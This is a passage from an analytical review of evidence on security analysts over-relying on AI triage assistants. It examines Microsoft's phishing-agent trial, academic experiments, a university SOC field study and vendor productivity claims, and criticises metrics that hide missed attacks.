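where TPR is their recall, and $T_m$ and $T_b$ are the average times they spend on a malicious and a benign email. Analysts with the agent see only the emails it flags. If π is the agent's precision and α the share of correctly flagged phishing emails that analysts confirm, they find

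$$\rho_{\text{agent}} = \frac{\pi \cdot \alpha}{\pi\,T_{TP} + (1-\pi)\,T_{FP}}$$

attacks per minute, where $T_{TP}$ and $T_{FP}$ are their average times on correctly and wrongly flagged emails. The productivity factor is the second rate divided by the first.

At the 11.8% phishing rate of the original 93 emails, the published averages imply that analysts find one attack every 25 minutes without the agent and one about every 3.2 minutes with an agent that makes no errors. That is nearly 8 times as fast, whereas the paper's factor of 6.5 implies about 3.8 minutes per attack. The gap probably arises because the formula uses times for flagged emails only, which the paper does not publish separately.

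The paper's appendix gives the agent's recall a symbol, σ, but the formula doesn't include it. An agent that misses more attacks sends analysts fewer emails, so the attacks they find and the minutes they spend fall in proportion and the rate stays the same. Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, 118 of them phishing, and the agent never raises a false alarm.

| Agent's recall | Phishing emails sent to analysts | Found by analysts | Closed unseen | Analyst hours | Productivity factor |
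|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 118 | 104 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 94 | 83 | 24 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 40% | 47 | 42 | 71 | 2.7 | 6.5 |

An agent that closes 71 attacks unseen scores exactly as well as one that closes none, and its analysts finish sooner.

Bono applied the same formula to the Blind group, whose members did not know that an agent had sorted their queue. By this estimate, 83% of the gain came from not reading the emails that the agent had judged benign, and 17% came from the verdicts and explanations.

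The factor also falls to 5.0 if the agent has 80% precision, and to 3.1 if, in addition, 20% of the emails are phishing. The factor of 6.5 depends on the agent's perfect score on the 93 emails, only 11 of which were phishing. An agent with 80% recall, which is close to Microsoft's internal measurements according to the paper, would catch all 11 about one time in twelve.

Attacks found per minute is still a sensible measure for a SOC that cannot read all its reports. With the same 1,000 emails, an agent with 80% precision and recall, and automatic closing, analysts need about seven hours and find 83 of the 118 attacks. Without the agent, they would get through about 180 emails in that time and find 17. Bono similarly argues that some organisations may have found too few attacks per hour to justify staffing this work at all. For them, automatic closing is a large improvement even though it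 misses some attacks. A SOC that already reads every report needs to know how many attacks it would miss by closing some automatically.

The paper's other headline result, a 77% improvement in accuracy, is a rise in F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from 0.53 to 0.93, again assuming an agent that makes no errors. Under that assumption, analysts with the agent automatically get 100% precision, since they never see a harmless email to flag by mistake. With the agent at 80% precision and recall, the improvement is 48%, all of it from precision. F1 weights precision and recall equally, although the trial's pay scheme treats misses as worse than false alarms.

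Microsoft's announcements dropped the qualifications. When the agent went on general release, *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (JeffreyPinkston, 2025) listed "6.5X more malicious alerts" without "per analyst minute". In March 2026, the Microsoft blog post *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) stated that the agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone. If analysts working alone find about 80% of the phishing emails, no agent could find 6.5 times as many. The same month, Microsoft (2026) attributed the 6.5 and 77% figures to "independent" randomised studies, although one of its own employees wrote this study. None of the three announcements mentions the analysts who missed planted attacks.

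### How many attacks each workflow finds

The table of analysts' answers is enough to compare four ways of working. An agent with 80% recall flags 80 of every 100 phishing emails and judges the other 20 benign, and the total found depends on what analysts do with each group.

| Workflow | Found among the 80 flagged | Found among the 20 judged benign | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic closing | 88% | None, because nobody looks | 70 |
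| Analysts review everything and see the verdicts | 88% | 54% | 81 |
| Analysts review everything without the agent | 82% | 83% | 82 |
| Analysts review everything but do not see benign verdicts | 88% | 83% | 87 |

Bono publishes the automatic closing figure. The others are weighted averages of the published rates. The last row is a projection, because no group in the trial worked that way, and it assumes that analysts who do not see a benign verdict are as alert as the control group. Its advantage over analysts working alone depends entirely on the difference between 88% and 82%, which was not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for its advantage over showing every verdict, which comes from the planted misses.

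(The paper's accuracy table puts the control group's recall at 79%, which doesn't quite match the 82% and 83% in its table of answers. The paper does not explain the difference, but automatic closing comes last with either figure.)

Automatic closing would match analysts working alone only if the agent's recall reached about 93%, or 90% using the lower figure for the control group. Analysts confirm only 88% of the phishing emails they receive, so they would find 88 in 100 even with a perfect agent.

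Automatic closing misses some attacks but saves a lot of time. Based on the trial's averages, the 1,000 reported emails would take about 39 hours for analysts working alone, 32 hours for full review with the verdicts shown, and 7 hours with automatic closing. Full review with the verdicts shown would find about 13 more attacks than automatic closing and take about 25 more hours, or about two hours for each additional attack.

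Bono concludes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs". With the agent at 80% precision and recall, recall was 70% with automatic closing and 79% in the control group. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates the loss at 4 points, with a *p*-value of 0.497, and treats it as no loss. But a *p*-value that high only means that chance could explain the difference. Working backwards from the estimate and its *p*-value gives a range of compatible effects from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 7. Bono's research question gives ±3 points as an example of an acceptable band, and the adjusted estimate falls outside it.

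The size of the adjustment is puzzling. Analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 points higher than others. Bono attributes this to their doing more of this work day to day. They made up 20% of the Aware group and 31% of the control group. That imbalance would account for about one point of recall, yet the adjustment reduces the loss from nine points to four. Differences between the more experienced groups might explain the rest, but the paper does not include those estimates.

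### Whether benign verdicts should close automatically

Bono concludes from the 46% and the 17% that analysts should not review benign verdicts at all. Bono argues that analysts tend to agree with a benign verdict whether or not it is right, so reviewing these verdicts takes a great deal of time and adds very little protection. Microsoft's product already works this way.

Analyst review takes time, but it provides more than "very little" protection. Even when shown the wrong verdict, 54% of analysts caught the planted attack, which nobody would have caught if the alert had been closed automatically.

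The same numbers can also be read as evidence against showing analysts a benign verdict before they have made up their own minds. Analysts who did not see the verdict caught 83% of the same kind of attack, so they could provide a useful second look, and showing them the verdict removed about a third of its value. The trial is much weaker evidence on whether analysts should review cleared emails at all, because Bono compared showing the verdict with closing the alert and never tested having analysts judge those emails independently.

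The Blind group comes closest to such a test, but the paper doesn't report its error rates. Its members saw the flagged emails first and the cleared ones afterwards, as the Aware group did, without seeing the verdicts. Catching about 83% of the planted misses would mean that the verdicts caused the Aware group's failures, while catching only 54% would mean that the order did, perhaps because a long run of harmless emails made analysts less watchful. Fatigue alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the planted miss came at about position 15 or 16 of 25 on average for the Aware group, only slightly later than the control group's 13.

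Hiding only the benign verdicts is also difficult, because analysts will soon work out that a blank means "benign". A SOC would have to hide both kinds until the analyst has judged the alert, and it might then lose whatever help the malicious verdicts give.

The trial gives weak support for having analysts review malicious verdicts, a step the product keeps. For every 100 emails that an agent with 80% precision flags, 80 are phishing and 20 are harmless. Analysts in the Aware group rejected 12% of the phishing emails and 46% of the planted false alarms. At those rates, they would reject about 10 real attacks and 9 false alarms. Analysts also have to act on flagged emails, for example by resetting a stolen password, so they may need to open them anyway.

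### Where the results may not carry over

The planted misses were phishing emails that the agent had classified correctly. The emails it really misses are probably harder to classify, and analysts working alone might catch fewer than 83% of them. That would make a second look less valuable than the worked comparison suggests. The borrowed explanations might bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because Bono's team chose them to fit the email, whereas a real explanation for a wrong verdict might contain a mistake that alerts the analyst.

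The trial was also short. Analysts had not used the agent before, were told how accurate it was, and worked with it for less than an hour. Analysts could become complacent over months of mostly correct verdicts, particularly since nobody at work is likely to tell them that one in twenty is wrong. Real reports also contain a smaller share of phishing emails than the trial's 20%.

Microsoft has since extended the agent beyond email. According to the company's documentation, the same agent, now called the Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent, also handles a set of cloud and identity alerts in preview and resolves those it judges false. Identity alerts include password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts. The evidence for a reported email fits in one folder, and an analyst can judge it in about two minutes. Identity and cloud alerts often need longer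 investigations, as cristinadagamah acknowledges, and an agent has to search logs for the evidence. Neither the agent's accuracy on email nor the analysts' 83% can be assumed to hold for those alerts.

Microsoft's role probably affected the choice of headline more than it affected the data. A company that wanted to hide overreliance would not have planted wrong verdicts or published the 46%. But the paper's recommendation matches how the product already worked, and its headline figure comes from the most favourable scenario. An outside team could run the missing comparison with the same emails. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners who ranked overreliance as a greater concern than invented output, proposes a similar experiment with senior and junior analysts under time pressure.

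## Other evidence on analysts who follow wrong advice

Bono planted the wrong verdicts in the phishing trial and could therefore count how many analysts accepted them. Other researchers have tested students and other non-analysts, followed one working SOC, or asked practitioners about their own habits. Their studies provide weaker evidence of how often analysts follow wrong advice, but better evidence of how they come to follow it.

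### Experiments with students and researchers

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, tested whether a language model helps people without expertise make security decisions. In the first of two studies, 34 people from computer science, other sciences, administration and the humanities judged whether emails were phishing. In the second, 24 people judged whether samples of network traffic were intrusions, using a table of measurements such as connection duration and port number. All 24 were studying or researching cybersecurity, but none was a professional analyst or had done this task before.

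Each participant judged three emails or two traffic samples alone, and the same number while chatting with an assistant. The phishing assistant ran on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and the intrusion assistant ran on GPT-4. In pilot studies, models that agreed too readily had swayed people's decisions, so the researchers instructed both assistants to reach their own conclusions.

| Task | Who judged | Attacks found (recall) | Malicious verdicts that were right (precision) |
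|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Person alone | 91% | 73% |
| Phishing | Assistant alone | 100% | 60% |
| Phishing | Person with assistant | 94% | 77% |
| Intrusion | Person alone | 59% | 73% |
| Intrusion | Assistant alone | 50% | 100% |
| Intrusion | Person with assistant | 75% | 78% |

People did better with the assistant on both tasks, and the largest gain was in the share of intrusions they found. But the published rates correspond to 18 of 24 intrusions found with the assistant and 24 of 41 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 41 is also higher than expected, because 24 people working alone should have judged 24 intrusions in total if the samples were split evenly. The unaided figures probably include first answers that participants gave before they consulted the assistant.

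Tariq and colleagues also tracked what happened when a participant and the assistant disagreed. Participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice 14 times on phishing and 14 times on intrusion. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice 3 times on phishing and 5 times on intrusion. They ignored good advice and stayed wrong 8 times on phishing and 6 times on intrusion.

Five is a small number, but the intrusion assistant seldom gave wrong advice. The researchers classed 13% of its answers as wrong, about six across 48 sessions, and another 31% as inconclusive. If each of the five cases followed one of the wrong answers, participants accepted nearly all of them. On phishing, about 12 of 138 answers were wrong, and participants gave up a right answer only three times. Most people have seen phishing emails and have some basis for disagreeing with a machine about one, whereas a newcomer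 has little basis for judging a table of port numbers. The comparison between the two tasks is loose because the assistants used different models and some people asked several questions about one email.

The assistants also erred in opposite directions. On its own, the phishing assistant found every phishing email but also flagged harmless ones. GPT-4 raised no false alarms but missed half the intrusions, despite instructions to treat every event as potentially malicious. Most of its wrong advice was therefore probably to call an attack normal. One participant described a case where the assistant pointed out several suspicious values but still called the sample normal, and the participant stuck with "intrusion".

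About half of the phishing assistant's answers were definite ("This is a phishing email") and the rest were hedged. Definite wording multiplied the odds that a participant followed the advice by nearly five, and Tariq and colleagues report that this held even when the advice was wrong. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* reports that in simulated alert triage, the phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts moved people towards overreliance or lasting scepticism.

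These participants resemble new recruits in their first hour on the job. They had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the network, and half of their examples were attacks. The results are reasonable evidence that beginners gain more than they lose from an assistant that is seldom wrong, but have little defence against its errors on an unfamiliar task. The results don't give an error rate for working analysts.

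Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, covered a wider range of tasks with fewer people. The tasks followed the syllabus of Security+, an entry-level professional certificate. With funding from the toolmaker Hilti, they ran two focus groups of master's students with cybersecurity backgrounds, one of eleven students who worked unaided and one of ten who could use any language model they liked. They recruited whoever was suitable and available, so the groups may have differed from the start.

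Students with a model did better on the routine tasks. Of these students, 88% recognised that a suspicious-looking email was harmless, compared with 18% of the unaided group. (A group of ten cannot give a figure of 88%, so some probably didn't answer.) The students with a model also ranked passwords more accurately and chose the right response to a security incident more consistently.

The advantage disappeared on one of the hard questions. The right answer was to share threat intelligence (information about attackers) with other organisations, but several students with a model chose automated response systems or deception technology (decoys that lure an intruder). Pekaric and colleagues suggest that the model's guidance was less useful for choosing between similar defences, and they warn that fluent answers can hide a lack of understanding. They don't report what the models told the students,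 so it is unclear whether these students followed bad advice or made the mistake themselves.

The paper's own chart contradicts its second example of bad advice. According to the text, students with a model often misapplied redundancy (keeping spare copies of systems and data) to stealthy long-term intrusions and previously unknown vulnerabilities. The chart shows that all of these students matched it to ransomware, which is a sensible choice.

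That chart does show that the supported students all gave the same answer for two of the four defences, while no more than 55% of the unaided group chose any one answer. Both unanimous answers were reasonable, but in a SOC such agreement would make a second analyst's check less useful, because two people who consult the same model are likely to make the same mistake.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

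Unlike students in an experiment, working analysts know what is normal on their own network. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts used that knowledge in the SOC of a large university. The researchers, from the University of South Florida and the state cybersecurity centre Cyber Florida, had funding from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Two doctoral students on the team worked shifts as Tier 1 analysts for about 14 months and built an assistant called the Companion to fit the way the job was already done.

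Given an alert, the Companion looks up the suspicious address in outside reputation services and finds which machine on campus contacted it and who owns that machine. It then drafts a closing report in the SOC's usual format. It can only read data, so it cannot close a ticket or lock an account. For most of the study it ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that the SOC hosted itself.

Other analysts could use the Companion only in the last four months. The study examines 108 tickets that six of them ran through it between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of the six ran 100 of these tickets. The SOC's managers had chosen experienced analysts to reduce the risk that they would overlook the Companion's errors. The analysts decided which tickets to use it on.

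In 98 of the 108 tickets (91%), the analyst's closing report reused some or all of the Companion's text. It would be easy to mistake this for a rate of agreement, but analysts often kept the evidence and discarded the conclusion. They deleted the recommended action in about a third of the tickets, and their verdict matched the Companion's in 72 (67%). The table compares the verdicts. (Some of its cells follow from the study's totals.)

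| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to benign. The Companion had rated most of these alerts uncertain. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a single detection rule, which fires when a machine contacts an address typical of a Cloudflare tunnel. These tunnels make a machine reachable from the internet through the infrastructure company Cloudflare, and analysts knew that students on a university network routinely set them up. Closing the alerts on that basis was a sensible use of the base rate, but an intruder can also set up a tunnel, and nobody independently checked the 15 closures.

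The Companion and the analyst disagreed outright on seven tickets. Each time, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues judged the Companion clearly wrong on only one. On that ticket, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their IP address. The detection rule flags such contact because password-stealing malware uses these sites, and the alert included a reference link to one sample of that malware. The Companion reported the sample as if it had been found on the machine.

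The other six could have been decided either way. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when its traffic matched a known attack pattern. In four of those five, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts saw nothing left to act on.

All seven disagreements are therefore about possible false alarms. If the Companion and the analyst both missed an attack, it would be among the 38 tickets in the top row, which the study counts as agreement. The analysts never overturned a benign draft, which could mean that all 38 tickets were harmless or that an analyst accepted a wrong verdict on an attack. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts had read the Companion's reasoning and were not independent judges of its accuracy. They suggest that outside analysts could redo some of the tickets.

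Rechecking these 38 tickets might reveal little. If one alert in 500 is an attack, a random set of 38 has only about a 7% chance of containing one. The real chance could be higher, because the tickets were not a random set and analysts closed 24 of the 108 as malicious. If a recheck found no attacks, it would still be unclear whether analysts would have caught one, because there were none to miss.

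The study does show that adding screenshots made analysts willing to rely on the Companion. In the first month they used it on only three tickets. Its drafts reported lookup results as text, which a model can invent, and one analyst insisted on repeating the queries by hand. The researchers then attached a screenshot of the page behind each lookup, taken by ordinary software that the model could not alter. The Companion's share of the SOC's tickets rose from about 1% in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four.

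Screenshots protect against invented results, but they don't show whether the Companion searched for the right thing. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often dismissed real attacks after a search returned nothing, and a screenshot of an empty search can be authentic even if the search was the wrong one. The analysts did notice some gaps. On 12 tickets, they identified a device, user or suspicious payload by hand after the Companion's tools had found nothing.

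One analyst also caught a made-up web address. A draft had listed it as suspicious, but it appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup, which the analyst discovered by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts remained vigilant. One case is weak evidence of that, especially since analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. On most of the others, they waited for the draft and then either used it or didn't.

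The format of a draft seems to have affected how much of it analysts kept. Halfway through the study, the researchers added a version of the standard instructions that changed only the report's layout. The median similarity between draft and closing report was 94% on the 15 tickets that used the new layout, compared with 70% on the 38 that used the old one. (A report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and machines.) Where analysts had written their own instructions, the median was 98%. The groups contained different tickets and analysts, so layout may not be the whole explanation. Still, if analysts accept more of an assistant's text after a redesign, that doesn't necessarily mean its verdicts have improved.

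On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. They may well have been right, since they knew the network better. But if one of those closures was a mistake, an investigator who later reads the closing report won't see that the draft had expressed doubt.

By the end, one of the heaviest users told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern about overtrust, but they point out that the Companion was an unofficial experiment that analysts used at their own risk, so some caution was to be expected. They don't know whether analysts would stay cautious if management formally approved the tool.

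### What practitioners say about themselves

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, six were managers or heads of security, and three were red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to test them. All had used language models.

The interviewers asked participants to rate five risks: invented output, bias, performance that declines over time, leaks of sensitive data, and overreliance. Overreliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could let real attacks through. The ranking depends partly on which risks the interviewers chose and how they defined them. For example, they left out attacks on the model itself, which many participants brought up unprompted.

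Most participants blamed overreliance on people more than on the technology, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. They named seven human factors:

- **Lack of expertise.** Analysts who know less trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do.
- **Familiarisation.** Constant use weakens the ability to check independently.
- **Normalisation.** As trust grows, people drift towards accepting answers uncritically.
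- **Time pressure.** A ready-made verdict is an attractive shortcut when the queue is long.
- **Burnout and fatigue.** Exhausted analysts have less attention left for evaluating an answer.
- **Presentation bias.** A model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.
- **Identification.** People feel less accountable for a decision they share with a machine.

A SOC manager described how several of these could combine. People find that a language model works in everyday life, then start using it at work, where it also works. At some point they skip the review because that is easier, and they keep skipping it until the model is making more and more of the decisions and "we are not even noticing it". The study classes this as something the manager expected, not something that had happened. It is still plausible, because skipping a review would usually turn out fine, so the analyst would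 see no reason to stop.

Overreliance would stop mattering if models never made errors, as one engineer argued. But as errors become rarer, analysts get less practice at noticing them. A more accurate assistant would cause fewer misses overall, although each remaining error might be more likely to get past the analyst.

A majority of the participants wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. Evidence on analysts' behaviour gives this preference some support. In the phishing trial, only the wrong benign verdicts clearly swayed analysts. In the university SOC, analysts lowered 8 of the 30 malicious verdicts and never questioned a benign one. People seem to check malicious verdicts more closely than benign ones. But if an assistant raised too many false alarms, people would eventually check them less carefully, as Axelsson feared.

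Security staff's online complaints about language models are mostly about errors they have noticed. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Opinions of the tools' speed were mostly favourable, but 55 opinions of their reliability were negative and only 3 were positive. Posters described models confidently making things up and the work of checking for this. One said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting its model as dealing with incidents. Only five posts described letting a model handle whole classes of alerts with minimal human involvement.

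Forum posts can't show how often people accept errors they haven't noticed, and Nath and colleagues could not verify that the posters held the jobs they claimed. Still, one post illustrates the difficulty of relying on human review. A self-described senior analyst reported that a model had cut average triage time from about 45 minutes to under 2, and that the team always verified its output. Both could be true if the model gathers the evidence and the verdict is obvious, but two minutes is too short to repeat much of a 45-minute investigation.

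### Who is most exposed

The evidence is mixed on whether novices are the most easily misled, though practitioners expect them to be. In the phishing trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found more of the phishing emails than their colleagues, but Bono did not report whether they were better at resisting wrong verdicts. In the study by Tariq and colleagues, participants gave up right answers more readily on the unfamiliar task. One participant in the phishing group reported changing an answer too easily for lack of expertise. Familiarity with the particular kind of alert may matter more than years in the profession.

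Expertise may also protect analysts better against false alarms than against missed attacks. The analysts in the university SOC rejected false alarms because they knew what was ordinary there, such as students running tunnels. That knowledge helps less against an attack that looks ordinary, such as an intruder using a stolen password during working hours. An assistant that calls the login benign confirms what the experienced analyst already expects. The study can't test this because it includes no known misses. It also has no novices for comparison, because the managers had excluded them.

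Pekaric and colleagues gave students a six-question test of psychological resilience and found that, among those with a model, the more resilient did much better (a rank correlation of 0.92 overall). They conclude that models amplify the strengths of resilient people and leave others behind. But this group had only ten members, and their resilience scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 on a scale from 6 to 30, so the result rests on differences of a point or two between a few people. On the hard tasks, where one would most expect misleading advice, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. These results give a SOC no good reason to choose its reviewers by their resilience scores.

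Some interviewees in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. Others thought models were most useful to junior staff. If both are right, the analysts who gain the most from models are also the least able to tell when a model is wrong. Nath and colleagues add that analysts have traditionally gained their expertise through the entry-level work that assistants are taking over. A SOC that still has experienced reviewers might not notice for years that it has trained nobody to replace them.

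None of these studies varied time pressure, so its effect is harder to establish. The phishing trial rewarded speed in every group, so it had no unhurried analysts for comparison. Tariq and colleagues gave participants sessions of 30 to 60 minutes for a handful of examples. The best reason to think that rushed analysts are more likely to follow wrong advice is still the link that Parasuraman and Manzey found between complacency and competing tasks.

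An assistant could relieve that pressure. The three main users of the Companion said it saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues estimate the saving at 30 to 50%. This estimate compares measured times with the analysts' recollections of earlier times, and for one of the three the measured median (about 21 minutes) was well above the 8 minutes recalled for a routine ticket. Another said the time saved went into examining tickets in more depth, which would make errors easier to catch. That benefit could be lost if the SOC's managers responded to faster triage by giving each analyst more tickets.

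## Reading vendors' productivity results

Vendors support their claims about assistants with larger studies than the one in the university SOC, and some are good experiments. But an assistant can do well in a productivity study even if analysts accept all its mistakes. Apart from the phishing trial, in which Bono planted wrong verdicts, the best-known vendor studies did not check whether analysts accepted the assistant's mistakes.

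### What the trials asked people to do

Microsoft began testing Security Copilot, the assistant in its Defender security software, in late 2023. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, tested 149 novices with basic IT skills and then 147 security professionals hired through a staffing agency. Everyone worked in the same Defender environment on two staged incidents, a ransomware attack and an email fraud. A random half of each group also had Copilot.

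Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, five about the facts of the incident and five about the right response. They also wrote a summary of the incident.

| Average score | Novices with Copilot | Novices without | Professionals with Copilot | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions (of 15) | 9.67 | 7.15 | 9.74 | 9.07 |
| Scripts (of 5) | 3.84 | 2.87 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
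| Incident facts (of 5) | 3.59 | 2.88 | 3.13 | 3.15 |
| Response (of 5) | 3.87 | 2.70 | 2.97 | 2.95 |
| Key facts in the summary (of 15) | 10.61 | 5.89 | 6.95 | 4.67 |

The headline gains are 35% more correct answers for novices and 7% for professionals. For professionals, that is two-thirds of one question, nearly all of it from the scripts. (The three sets of five questions add up to more than the totals, perhaps because the averages cover slightly different people. Adding them up gives professionals a gain of about 4%.)

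Both incidents were attacks, and participants did not have to decide whether they were. The trials therefore measured how well people understand and write up an incident already recognised as an attack. Participants could not make the most serious error in triage, which is closing an attack as harmless.

Even with Copilot, participants got about five of fifteen questions wrong. Edelman and colleagues don't report what Copilot advised on those questions, so some participants may have followed bad advice and others may have ignored good advice. The scores on the response questions are slight evidence that some ignored good advice, because novices scored higher than professionals (3.87 against 2.97) when both had Copilot. If both groups answered the same questions, Copilot's advice was probably good and the professionals used it less.

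The written summaries are harder to interpret. Microsoft's experts listed 15 key facts, and a language model counted how many appeared in each summary. The model was not told to check for unsupported claims, so a summary with seven correct facts and an invented one got the same content score as a summary with only the seven. Participants could also paste in Copilot's summary, so the 49% higher content score for professionals partly measures Copilot's own writing.

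Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched what Copilot can do. Triage consists largely of what they call "figuring out what needs figuring out", and they say they have only some evidence that Copilot would be as good at that.

Another well-known experiment, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), used alerts that were already past triage. It compared analysts working with and without an AI agent that Dropzone AI sells for investigating alerts. The Alliance is a non-profit industry body, and Dropzone AI is a corporate member that supported the project. According to the Alliance's press release (2025), the company had no influence on the content.

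The researchers randomly assigned 148 participants to use either Dropzone AI or ordinary tools (Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel). Each participant investigated two simulated alerts, one about public access to cloud storage and one about failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords, and decided whether each case needed further action. The researchers then compared the participants' reports with reference answers written by experts.

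Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the report as studying alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". If both alerts needed further action, as this suggests, a participant who escalated everything would have scored 100%. The Alliance's summaries give no error rate for Dropzone AI's own verdicts. Of the participants who had the product, 3% reached the wrong conclusion on the first alert and 15% on the second, but it isn't clear whether the product had misled them.

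Virtualization Review's article cites the participants' confidence as evidence that the gains did not come from overreliance. But people who accept a wrong verdict can be just as confident as people who have checked a correct one. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in this study, since both groups rated theirs at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4 even though the group without the product was less accurate.

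### Accuracy figures that disagree

The gain for novices in the Copilot trial appears as both 35% and 44%. The 35% in the January white paper is the figure to use. The 44% comes from Edelman (2024), *Selected Copilot Experiments*, a set of slides dated May 2024 that most likely repeats a draft from November 2023. According to a footnote in the white paper, the researchers had revised their results since that draft, after changing the rules for excluding participants and improving the questions they gave to the language model that graded the summaries.

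The revision also cut the gain in the content of novices' summaries from 151% to 80%. Edelman and colleagues describe the results as "qualitatively and directionally unchanged", which is true, but changing the exclusions and the grading removed nearly half of the reported improvement. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports a similar trial, in which Copilot users' free-text answers contained 146% more of the relevant facts, but the gain on multiple-choice questions was 12% and not statistically significant. Bono and Xu attribute the difference to the complexity of the tasks. It could also come from the grading, since counting facts favours a tool that writes long, complete answers.

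Other organisations have mixed up the results for the two groups of participants. The consultancy KPMG (2025) advertises 22% faster incident management and 43% more accurate incident response. Both numbers match the white paper, but the 22% is for professionals and the 43% is for novices. Professionals were 1% more accurate on the response questions and took 26% longer to answer them. Edelman and colleagues attribute the delay to Copilot's loading time, which was often more than 20 seconds, on what was already the shortest task.

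The Cloud Security Alliance's figures conflict as well. Its headline is that analysts with Dropzone AI were "22–29% more accurate". The raw rates are in the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025):

| Alert | With Dropzone AI | Without | Without, in Virtualization Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | 97% | 68% | 86% |
| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 81% |

The headline figures are differences in percentage points, 29 on the first alert and 22 on the second, though the press release gives them in the opposite order. Only the Alliance's own rates produce those differences, so those rates are probably the right ones. If the magazine's figures are correct instead, the gain on the failed logins is only four points, which could easily be chance with about 74 people in each group.

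The Alliance also reports that Dropzone AI made analysts more resistant to fatigue. From the first alert to the second, report completeness fell 29% without the product and 16% with it. But the two alerts were of different kinds, and participants seem to have taken them in the same order, so the second may have given them less to write about. Two investigations are also weak evidence of how analysts perform at the end of an eight-hour shift.

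### Fewer reopened incidents

Microsoft has also studied customers' records of analysts working on their own alerts. A study from November 2024 found that Copilot was associated with a 30% shorter time to resolve an incident three months after adoption. Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, then measured how often analysts reopened resolved incidents. They reasoned that a reopened incident had been resolved wrongly the first time, so fewer reopenings mean better first decisions.

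The study matched 378 organisations that had adopted Copilot with similar organisations that had not, using industry, country, segment and the number of Microsoft security licences. It then compared how the two groups' reopening rates changed over the same months. By the third month after adoption, incidents at organisations with Copilot were 68.44% less likely to reopen. The estimated falls for the first two months were only about a third each, and the second month's was not statistically significant.

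The 68.44% fall depends on which organisations the analysis includes. Bono and colleagues left out those that reopened more than 80% of their incidents, which is reasonable because a SOC that reopens nearly everything probably has an unusual workflow. With these organisations included, the fall was only 18.90% (*p* = 0.137). Three other versions of the analysis gave falls of 70 to 74%, with *p*-values between 0.126 and 0.137. Every version shows a fall, but only the published headline result is statistically significant.

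Adopters may also differ from non-adopters in ways the matching missed. Bono and colleagues give the example of a security department that uses a budget increase both to buy Copilot and to hire analysts. They also point out that the organisations most likely to benefit are the most likely to buy.

Microsoft's *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, a 2025 e-book, presents the 68.44% under the claim that teams are "getting it right the first time", without these qualifications. But even a solid 68% would not establish that. An incident reopens only if someone made a mistake and someone later noticed it:

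$$\text{reopened incidents} = \text{wrong closures} \times \text{share of them that someone discovers}$$

The number falls if analysts make fewer mistakes, and it also falls if they discover fewer of them. Suppose a SOC handles 1,000 incidents, 20 of them attacks, and that analysts only ever reopen attacks they had closed as harmless. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Before the assistant | With the assistant |
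|---|---|---|
| Average time to resolve an incident | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Attacks closed as harmless | 5 | 8 |
| Of these, later reopened | 4 | 2 |
| Attacks that stay closed | 1 | 6 |

Before the SOC adopted the assistant, an analyst who had mistakenly closed an attack would often see another alert from the same machine a few days later and reopen the old incident. With the assistant, the new alert arrives with a verdict of "benign" and an explanation that refers to the earlier closure, and the analyst agrees again. The SOC's manager sees incidents resolved 60% faster and half as many reopened, while the number of attacks that nobody is investigating has risen from one to six.

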